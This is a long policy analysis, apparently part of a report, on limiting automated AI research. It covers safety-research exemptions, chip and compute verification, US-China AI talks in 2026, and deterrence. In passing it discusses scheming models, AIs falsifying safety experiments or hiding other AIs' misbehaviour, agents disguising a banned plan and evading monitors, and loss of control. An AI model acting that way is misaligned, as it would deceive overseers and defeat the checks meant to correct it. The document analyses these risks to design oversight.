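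Papers that are each sound can still mislead as a group if they share an untested assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its next model is scheming, and its AIs produce ten reassuring papers, each of which would be twice as likely to appear if the model were safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls below 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of scheming at 33 per cent. AIs with the same training would probably share many assumptions.

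Hendrycks and colleagues are even more pessimistic about a recursion. They distinguish "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and tests of success, from "wicked" problems, in which every attempted solution changes the problem. They class making today's AIs follow instructions as tame, but steering a population of rapidly changing AIs as wicked. They compare steering such a population to keeping a large institution from drifting away from its mission. On this view, no discovery could solve the problem permanently, because safeguards would have to change along with the AIs.

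They add that developers can't rehearse the later stages of a recursion without risking the disaster they want to prevent, and that loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if people run a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. That judgement about loss of control is easier to accept for a full-speed recursion than for a slow one in which people stop to check each new generation.

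Thorough human review would be the last safeguard, but it would cap "machine speed at human speed". Carlsmith's looser arrangement, in which people step in only when they see a problem, avoids that delay, but people check much less of the work. Suppose AIs write 100 research reports a day, two of them seriously wrong, and people have time to read five. In a month, they would read 150 of the 3,000 reports and come across about three of the 60 bad ones. They might learn roughly how often the AIs made mistakes, but they wouldn't know which unread reports to distrust.

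The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Hendrycks and colleagues also say that AIs would have to research better safeguards during a recursion. Anyone who accepts their whole argument therefore has a reason to let AIs begin that research early, while people can still check the results.

### Whether safety research can be told apart

An exemption for safety research would require a way to distinguish it from capability research. Chen and colleagues' system shows how difficult that would be, because the same agents, chips and scoring system would be doing capability research if someone replaced the tests of deception with tests of programming skill. According to *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment*, many alignment tasks are plausibly ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, which involves writing complex code, using computing power and finding good data.

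Researchers disagree about which results count as safety. Hendrycks and colleagues list making AIs follow instructions as part of preventing loss of control, while Chen and colleagues use an instruction-following test to check that their methods haven't damaged general ability. Reducing how often a model invents facts makes it both safer and easier to sell.

| Kind of work | How people can check it | Overlap with capability research |
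|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure, such as invented facts | Scores on agreed tests | Large, since the training methods are the same |
| Making models follow instructions | Scores on agreed tests | Almost complete |
| Studying how agents could evade monitors | Whether the evasion works | Small, but it looks like misuse |
| Judging whether a new model is safe to use | Expert opinion | Small |
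| Strengthening defences against epidemics | Trials and exercises | Small |

The research that people can check most reliably is often the hardest to distinguish from capability work, so exempting everything that has a clear test would allow a good deal of capability research. Judging a new model's safety is easy to recognise as safety work, but Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors there. Exempting everything that is clearly about safety would therefore leave AIs to make the judgements where mistakes matter most.

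Clymer and colleagues do not separate research by purpose. Their test for when AIs have automated most of a laboratory's research counts experiments, infrastructure and security work together, and their safeguards apply to all of it. They say developers should understand how their systems were trained and tested, and should not rely on AIs to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Developers should also be able to detect agents using large amounts of computing power in unintended ways, including for research on defeating safety measures.

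A safety team might study that same subject to improve its monitors. Inspectors therefore couldn't tell from an experiment's topic whether it was allowed, and would need to know who had authorised it. Clymer and colleagues also warn that misaligned AIs might falsify safety experiments or fail to report bad behaviour by other AIs. An exemption that reduced oversight of safety research would make sabotage easier where it would do the most harm.

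IFP's plan to redirect people and computing power relies more heavily on the distinction. A company that serves more customers or develops an AI to design medicines leaves records that outsiders can examine. Work on society's defences, such as better preparation for epidemics, is also fairly distinct from AI development. But IFP also counts research on the safety of AI models, and AI development would be easiest to relabel as safety research. The plan leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. IFP presents safety research as a way to let automated AI research continue, so its success would bring forward the time for a recursion.

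### Permissions and how developers could abuse them

A complete exemption for safety research would be the easiest permission to abuse. A developer could describe any project as safety research, and the description would often be partly right. Carlsmith acknowledges that the idea of using AI for safety could provide cover for dangerous capability work, but answers that if the idea is sound, people should look for other ways to prevent the abuse. He also thinks safety projects add little to the enormous sums already spent on capability. That is reasonable while capability research is unrestricted, but under a red line the exempt projects might be the main way capability kept advancing.

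A cap on computing power would limit the damage. Chen and colleagues' agents needed little computing power. If each of the 1,601 methods took its full half-hour, the training would have occupied one chip for about 33 days, not counting the scoring or the agents' own computing. A small allowance could therefore cover a lot of this kind of research. The cap would do more harm to research on failures that appear only in large models or after days of work. It would also leave room for capability work that relies on small experiments, which Eth and Davidson expect AIs to make better use of.

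It also matters whether the allowance is a fixed amount of computing power or a share of the total. OpenAI's pledge covered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If a company's total then doubled every seven months, like the world's AI capacity, that fixed amount would be less than 0.2 per cent of the total four years later. A cap set as a share, by contrast, would let exempt research grow as fast as the total. An absolute limit would be easier to maintain, although it too would need revising as algorithms improved. Outsiders would also have to measure actual use. The public learned from people close to the team, not from published records, that OpenAI had not met its pledge.

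Requiring human approval would keep people involved, but approving every experiment would be impractical. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers would take one person 40 working weeks. If the rule were too loose, a developer could have someone approve the whole programme once and treat everything after that as permitted. Approval would be more useful at two points, when someone sets the goal and tests for a batch of research, and when someone decides whether a finished method may be used on the next model. At the second point, a person might review ten winning methods instead of 1,601 attempts. The reviewer should not rely on the AIs' own account, given the eight attempts to disguise a banned plan.

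Requiring developers to share every exempt method with rivals would make relabelling capability work as alignment research less attractive, because they would give away any capability gains hidden in those methods. Publication is practical for at least some of this research, since Chen and colleagues released their code and tests. But a developer could share late or leave out the details that made a method work. Chen and colleagues' code would also help a rival automate research of any kind, and an AI that had read about a monitor might evade it more easily.

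In a joint laboratory, staff from each country could watch the experiments as they happened, which would make the experiments harder to mislabel. A joint safety project could begin with weaker models, long before the supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. But each government might send staff mainly to learn and keep its best work at home. The country that was behind would probably gain more, so the leader would have less reason to bring its strongest agents.

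Some of these permissions work better together if the limit applies to the research's results, whatever its stated purpose. AIs could run safety experiments on existing models within an absolute computing limit, but people would have to review any method before it was used to train a successor. Inspectors could also extend Chen and colleagues' ability check to reject methods that made a model clearly more capable as well as clearly less capable, allowing for statistical error.

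A developer could still improve capabilities through a series of small gains. If the margin of error was two points, ten methods that each added one point would all pass and together add ten, so each model would have to be compared with the original one. Some useful discoveries would not show up in the score. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, and a way to teach ordinary skills with similarly little data would speed up capability research even if the first model trained with it was no better than before. Someone who understood the method would have to recognise that possibility, which is a reason to have reviewers from outside the company that stands to profit from the method.

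## Replacing the threat with verified limits on automated AI research

Outside reviewers can check a company's research only if the company lets them in, and a rival government would also have to trust their reports. Both would require an agreement, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will produce. They list four things that would steady the standoff: espionage, sabotage, verification and joint off-switches. A state can spy and sabotage alone, but it needs its rival's consent to inspect a laboratory or share an off-switch, so replacing the threat means relying more on measures that need consent.

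Barnett and Scher strongly prefer an agreement to a standoff, but they list how to get from a standoff to an agreement among their open research questions. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression and shared benefits as possible ways to do it, without claiming that either would work.

### Steps from standoff to agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues describe parts of a settlement but give no timetable. The parts can be ordered by how much each requires of the two governments.

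Talks are the least demanding option. Each government would say which projects it fears and how it would respond to them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its datacentres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Outsiders could probably spot a buried datacentre during the years it took to build. Computer security would be harder to judge because it keeps out both thieves and saboteurs, so the governments would have to agree on what counts as fortification.

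Each country could then declare its large computing sites and the number of chips at each. The declaration would not limit anything by itself, but other countries could ask about any large site missing from the list. The list would have to include chips rented abroad, because American and Chinese developers both use a lot of computing power in other countries, according to IFP. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

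Each country might agree to run automated research on no more than a fixed number of its declared chips and to use the rest for customers or supervised work. Inspectors would check both the list of declared chips and compliance with the limit.

The order of these steps could be as contentious as their content. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. In AI, the leading country would want working inspections before it slowed down, and the country behind would want to see that slowdown before opening its own sites. If both took small matching steps, such as opening one site each to inspection, either side would risk less by going first.

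Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch only in passing. Barnett and Scher describe their own version in more detail, as the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it on demand. They argue that even people who doubt AI will escape control should want one, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

The switch's usefulness would depend on who could use it. If both governments had to agree, it would help in an emergency that both recognised, but it would not stop a developer that was ahead. If either could stop a project alone, the country behind would have its rival's consent to do what it might otherwise attempt through sabotage, and it could act on a suspicion without damaging anything. Either government could abuse this power, but if each wrongly stopped the work for two weeks a year, the project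 would lose less than 8 per cent of its time. The host country could still seize the site and disable the switch, but its rival would at least know that it had done so.

Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal ends with a slow, "multilaterally supervised" recursion whose benefits states would share. They place it in a period of economic growth and easing tensions, and say that any recursion should follow extensive preparation and happen without extreme competitive pressure. Supervision fits awkwardly with their definition of a recursion as fully autonomous. Supervised recursion makes most sense as autonomous research between checkpoints, with people from several countries testing each generation of AIs before it starts developing the next.

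Testing time would then largely determine how fast software improved. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling in one month, five doublings would take about three months without pauses. If reviewers spent three months on each generation, the same five doublings would take about 18 months. Software would still improve faster than it did in early 2025, when it doubled about every six months, but rivals would have time to object. A government that gained confidence in the tests might want to shorten them, so the agreement would need a rule for changing the length of reviews.

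Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that could host such a project. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would share control equally and split the profits equally through taxes. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, because otherwise each country would suspect the other of racing in secret. In return, the two governments would need to be open with each other only about their best models. As evidence that rivals can be this open, Goldstein and Salib cite New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, though they acknowledge that its inspections have broken down.

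### Whether a threat can win the inspections it needs

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis objects that a state would need those inspections to know when to act on the threat. He sees only one way out of this circularity, which is to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets outside AI. He says this is apparently unprecedented and that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and he warns that anything they disclosed under that pressure would need the closest scrutiny.

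Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not rush to build verification without a strong reason, and that maintaining a deterrence regime would give them one. They add that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. On their account, the threat makes states want an agreement and makes it enforceable. They expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

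A badly informed threat may frighten an innocent state more than a well-informed one, which makes the reply stronger than it looks. Suppose a rival government's spies raise a false alarm about a harmless project in 10 per cent of years, and the government responds to half of these alarms with sabotage. If each attack does 10 units of damage to the developer's country, that country's expected loss is 0.5 units a year. If inspections cut false alarms to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.1. The country should therefore accept inspections as long as the secrets it gives away are worth less than 0.4 units a year. Poor intelligence would be enough to start states accepting inspections, and each innocent state that opened its sites would make the remaining refusals more suspicious.

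The same country could hide or harden its project instead. If that cut the expected loss just as much and cost only 0.2 a year, it would be the better choice unless inspections cost even less. So states would have to reach an understanding against fortification before they spent money on concealment. The calculation also assumes a government that sometimes attacks harmless projects, which is what critics of MAIM fear most.

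### Why arms control is rare

Even a state that wanted inspections might find none that it could accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) starts from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Two states that arm against each other could often negotiate the same outcome and save the money, yet they seldom do. The paper's main explanation is that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure its rival of compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. According to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Vaynman, information that one state collects to monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage by revealing other capabilities or targets.

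An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely reveal enough information to satisfy the inspector. Otherwise, no inspection will work for both states, even if both prefer a deal.

Inspectors need fairly little access to verify limits on enriched uranium, because they can weigh the material and test a sample without learning how to build a warhead. They need much more access to verify limits on an intelligence recursion, because they have to know who chose the experiments and whether anyone understood them. The plans and messages that would show this also contain the developer's best ideas, so the developer can safely share little of them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology, and the chips that run automated research have many such uses.

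The threat of sabotage reduces b further because a rival can use a list of sites to choose targets, as Iran's case suggested. Threats may therefore give a state more reason to want inspections while making it riskier to accept them.

Negotiators can narrow the gap by choosing a limit that takes less information to check, such as a number of chips, or by finding ways to check that reveal less. Vaynman, in a book on arms control, finds that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings tend to hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China have no informal understanding about automated research, and each expects the other to cheat, so by her account a deal between them would probably come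 during a political change and involve intensive verification.

### What each verification method could show

IFP says that no technology for verifying how a rival uses its computing power is mature, and that by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Some methods governments could use are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | What it could show about a recursion | State of the method in late 2026 |
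|---|---|---|
| Chip location | How many chips a country could use for one | Feasible on some existing chips, but not yet a general requirement |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether a site is training models or answering requests | Experimental |
| Records of computing use | Whether a site ran the jobs it declared | Experimental |
| AI inspectors | Whether people or AIs directed the research | Speculative |
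| Embedded evaluators | Whether people or AIs directed the research | Possible now if a company agrees, but untried between rival states |

Location checks work by timing a chip's replies to queries. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than 100 km from the computer that sent the query. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early. Hendrycks and colleagues think the method could place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and that a firmware update could add it to chips such as Nvidia's H100. IFP wants Congress to require location checks on AI chips. But the checks don't identify who is using a chip. If the White House is right about Kimi K3, they would have shown the chips to be in Thailand and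 missed the Chinese company using them. Each country would also want to examine any tracking software the other had written.

Power monitoring would use meters attached to a datacentre's existing equipment. The meters could detect a training run, in which the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together, but AI systems doing research would look like AI systems serving customers. Network monitoring could help, because answers to customers leave the site, while messages between AI researchers can stay inside it. A site that computed constantly but sent little data out would warrant an inquiry. However, text takes up so little network capacity that a developer could fake the customer traffic. A million words a second is about six megabytes a second, which many home internet connections could carry.

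IFP describes spot checks that inspectors could use to verify records of computing use. An automatic system reruns a small sample of a site's jobs, without showing anyone their content, and compares the results with the record. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of its jobs, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had falsified 0.1 per cent, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Training runs don't repeat exactly, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Inspectors could use spot checks to enforce a cap on computing power, but neither spot checks nor electricity meters would let them tell a recursion from supervised research.

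An AI inspector could try to verify the limits without exposing a rival's secrets. IFP describes a trusted AI that would read sensitive material inside a rival's systems, give a minimal answer such as whether the agreement had been broken, and then have its memory wiped. Claude's ratings for Anthropic's index of research automation suggest how this might work, but a rival would not trust a judge that the developer had built. The two countries would have to train an inspector together or each supply one, and each would worry that the other had hidden instructions in it. The developer could also give the inspector false records. Even short answers can together reveal sensitive information, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million, so the agreement would have to fix the questions in advance.

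Embedded evaluators are people who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Using them requires no new technology, and they are the best placed to notice that a committee meets only once a year or that an employee approves plans without reading them. They would also learn the most, so Coe and Vaynman's problem is most severe with them. An American company might admit an independent American evaluator but refuse one chosen by Beijing. Staff from a neutral body might satisfy both governments, though they too could leak information or spy. IFP suggests that the United States and China discuss whether to inspect each other or use a third party.

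IFP's plan for speeding up this work centres on a consortium of government, companies and charities. Its most unusual proposal is a contest for teams, perhaps from national AI institutes and companies. Each team would get a small cluster of chips, sign mock agreements about its use, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that someone else had cheated. Unlike ordinary prototypes, this would test the methods against people trying to defeat them. IFP also wants the American defence research agency, DARPA, to run a programme modelled on Project Vela, which the agency ran to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Vela's task was easier because nuclear explosions give off signals that satellites and seismographs can detect from far away.

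If companies or governments need a deal before these methods are ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking. The agencies would be needed in any case, because every method in the table except chip location works only at sites inspectors know about.

### How many AI researchers an undeclared site could run

How well inspectors must account for chips depends on what a country could do with the chips they miss. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips, each AI researcher needs four of them, and each researcher works at 100 times human speed, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration. Four chips per researcher is an assumption, and the real number could be several times higher or lower.

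| Undeclared share | Undeclared chips | AI researchers if all the chips run them | AI researchers if nine-tenths of the chips run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 5,000 | 1,250 | 125 |
| 1 per cent | 50,000 | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| 5 per cent | 250,000 | 62,500 | 6,250 |

The 10,000 copies in the illustration would fit on 40,000 chips, or 0.8 per cent of the country's stock. If their experiments needed another 360,000 chips, nine times as many, the copies and experiments together would use 8 per cent. The last column is the safer guide for a project that runs entirely in secret. But a cheat could keep the AI researchers on hidden chips and send their experiments to declared sites under employees' names, in which case the third column would apply.

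40,000 chips would draw 56 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. A satellite analyst might well notice one site of that size, but probably not the same chips split across 20 sites of under 3 megawatts each.

As software improved, the allowance for missing chips would have to shrink, like any numerical cap on computing power. If each automated researcher needed one chip instead of four, 10,000 researchers could run on 0.2 per cent of the stock. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring security against terrorists and other rogue actors by counting the high-end chips whose location is unknown. The same count would work for an agreement between states, and on these assumptions it would have to stay in the low tens of thousands at most.

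Allowing both countries the same percentage of missing chips would also treat them unequally. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If the 5 million chips were American, China would have the equivalent of 500,000, and a 1 per cent error would allow 12,500 AI researchers to go undetected in the United States and 1,250 in China. China could reasonably insist on the same fixed number of missing chips for both sides, which would require American records to be ten times as accurate as China's.

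### Diplomacy and pacing proposals in 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was a "protocol", particularly one to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Keeping models from non-state actors is easier to agree on than limiting automated research, because neither government gains when a terrorist obtains a model.

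The pressure to discuss automated research came largely from people doing it. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. IFP examined the letter and found that the signatories gave no specific justification for either claim, and that their request could cover many different policies. It found some evidence that full automation was approaching but much less evidence about how dangerous it would be.

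IFP's own plan would have developers move people and chips elsewhere only after they passed a threshold. Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations that IFP thinks would be worthwhile even if the danger is small. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Neither company agreed to stop at a particular level of automation. Still, any limit would need a trusted measure of how much research AIs were directing, and the evaluators could give their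 governments one.

Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They did not settle on a name for the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, therefore doesn't mean that either government had agreed to discuss superintelligence in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose, the Greek news site InfoCom reported.

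Analysts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a notification system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a notification was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

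On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun, that the two countries were establishing the channel, and that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The report, from a Russian state outlet, gives only the American account.

These arrangements complete only part of the first step towards an agreement on recursion. A hotline for accidents would not cover a recursion that went as its developer planned. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is the closest either government came to the idea behind the red line. Negotiators could build on it by asking which decisions in a research project would require human judgment. IFP proposes that the two countries use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on automated research and discuss which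 verification methods to use. It notes that American and Chinese companies signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead in AI from about eight months to more than two years, mainly by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It argues that a longer lead would give more time to manage the risks and strengthen America's position in negotiations. Goldstein and Salib think rivals have most reason to cooperate when they are evenly matched, which suggests that a longer lead would make cooperation less likely. China might accept limits sooner if it had no hope of catching up, but it would also have more to fear from an American recursion and more reason to cheat.

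MIRI published the most ambitious proposal, a draft international agreement, in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train models, track AI chips, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. The research ban goes much further than a red line at recursion because it would apply to people as well as AIs. Inspectors would have to decide which research advanced AI too far, but not whether a person or an AI had directed an experiment. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

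### Sabotage, sanctions or mutual interest

Governments would need a reason to comply with any of these proposals. For Hendrycks and colleagues, that reason is the threat of force. Other possible reasons are fear of sanctions and a shared belief that an intelligence recursion is dangerous.

Suppose again that a supervised programme inside the limit is worth 6 to a state, a successful recursion is worth 10, and a programme that rivals have wrecked is worth nothing. Suppose also that the state might lose control of its recursion, which would be a loss of 10, and that sanctions would fall on 80 per cent of states that cheat without stopping their projects.

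| Chance of losing control, as the state sees it | Value of a recursion if nobody responds | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it | Loss from sanctions needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 per cent | 5 |
| 5 per cent | 9 | 33 per cent | 3.75 |
| 10 per cent | 8 | 25 per cent | 2.5 |
| 20 per cent | 6 | none | none |

A state that puts the danger at 20 per cent has no reason to cheat, so an agreement between two such states could rest on mutual interest, without threats. It would still need good inspections, because the supervised programme is worth 6 only if the other side also holds back. If one government puts the danger at 20 per cent and the other at 5, only the second needs deterring. Joint research on how a recursion might go wrong could therefore partly replace a threat, provided that both governments believed the results.

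Sanctions carry less risk of war, but they leave the project running, and a recursion might be over in months, before the loss of trade had hurt very much. The United States and China could also hurt each other economically. The September summit produced an understanding on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two governments were still working on American concerns about rare earths from China. They could make such arrangements depend on compliance with limits on AI, but then any quarrel over tariffs could endanger the limits too, and they had extended their trade truce by only two months.

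Sabotage can stop an AI project directly, and a state can attempt it without allies. But it risks escalation, and an agreement that relied on sabotage would have to limit how well each side could protect its own laboratories.

Some supporters of a treaty would still back it with the threat of force. Abecassis notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His threat would apply to breaches of a limit that governments had agreed on, whereas under MAIM a state might act on its own judgement of a rival's project.

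An agreement could narrow the threat further if the two governments promised never to attack a declared and inspected site, to deal with suspicions there through questions, visits and the joint off-switch, and to reserve sabotage for large hidden sites. Declaring a site would then protect it, which would weaken the objection that a list of sites is a list of targets. China would have to weigh that promise against the United States' bombing of Iranian sites that Iran had declared and opened to inspectors.
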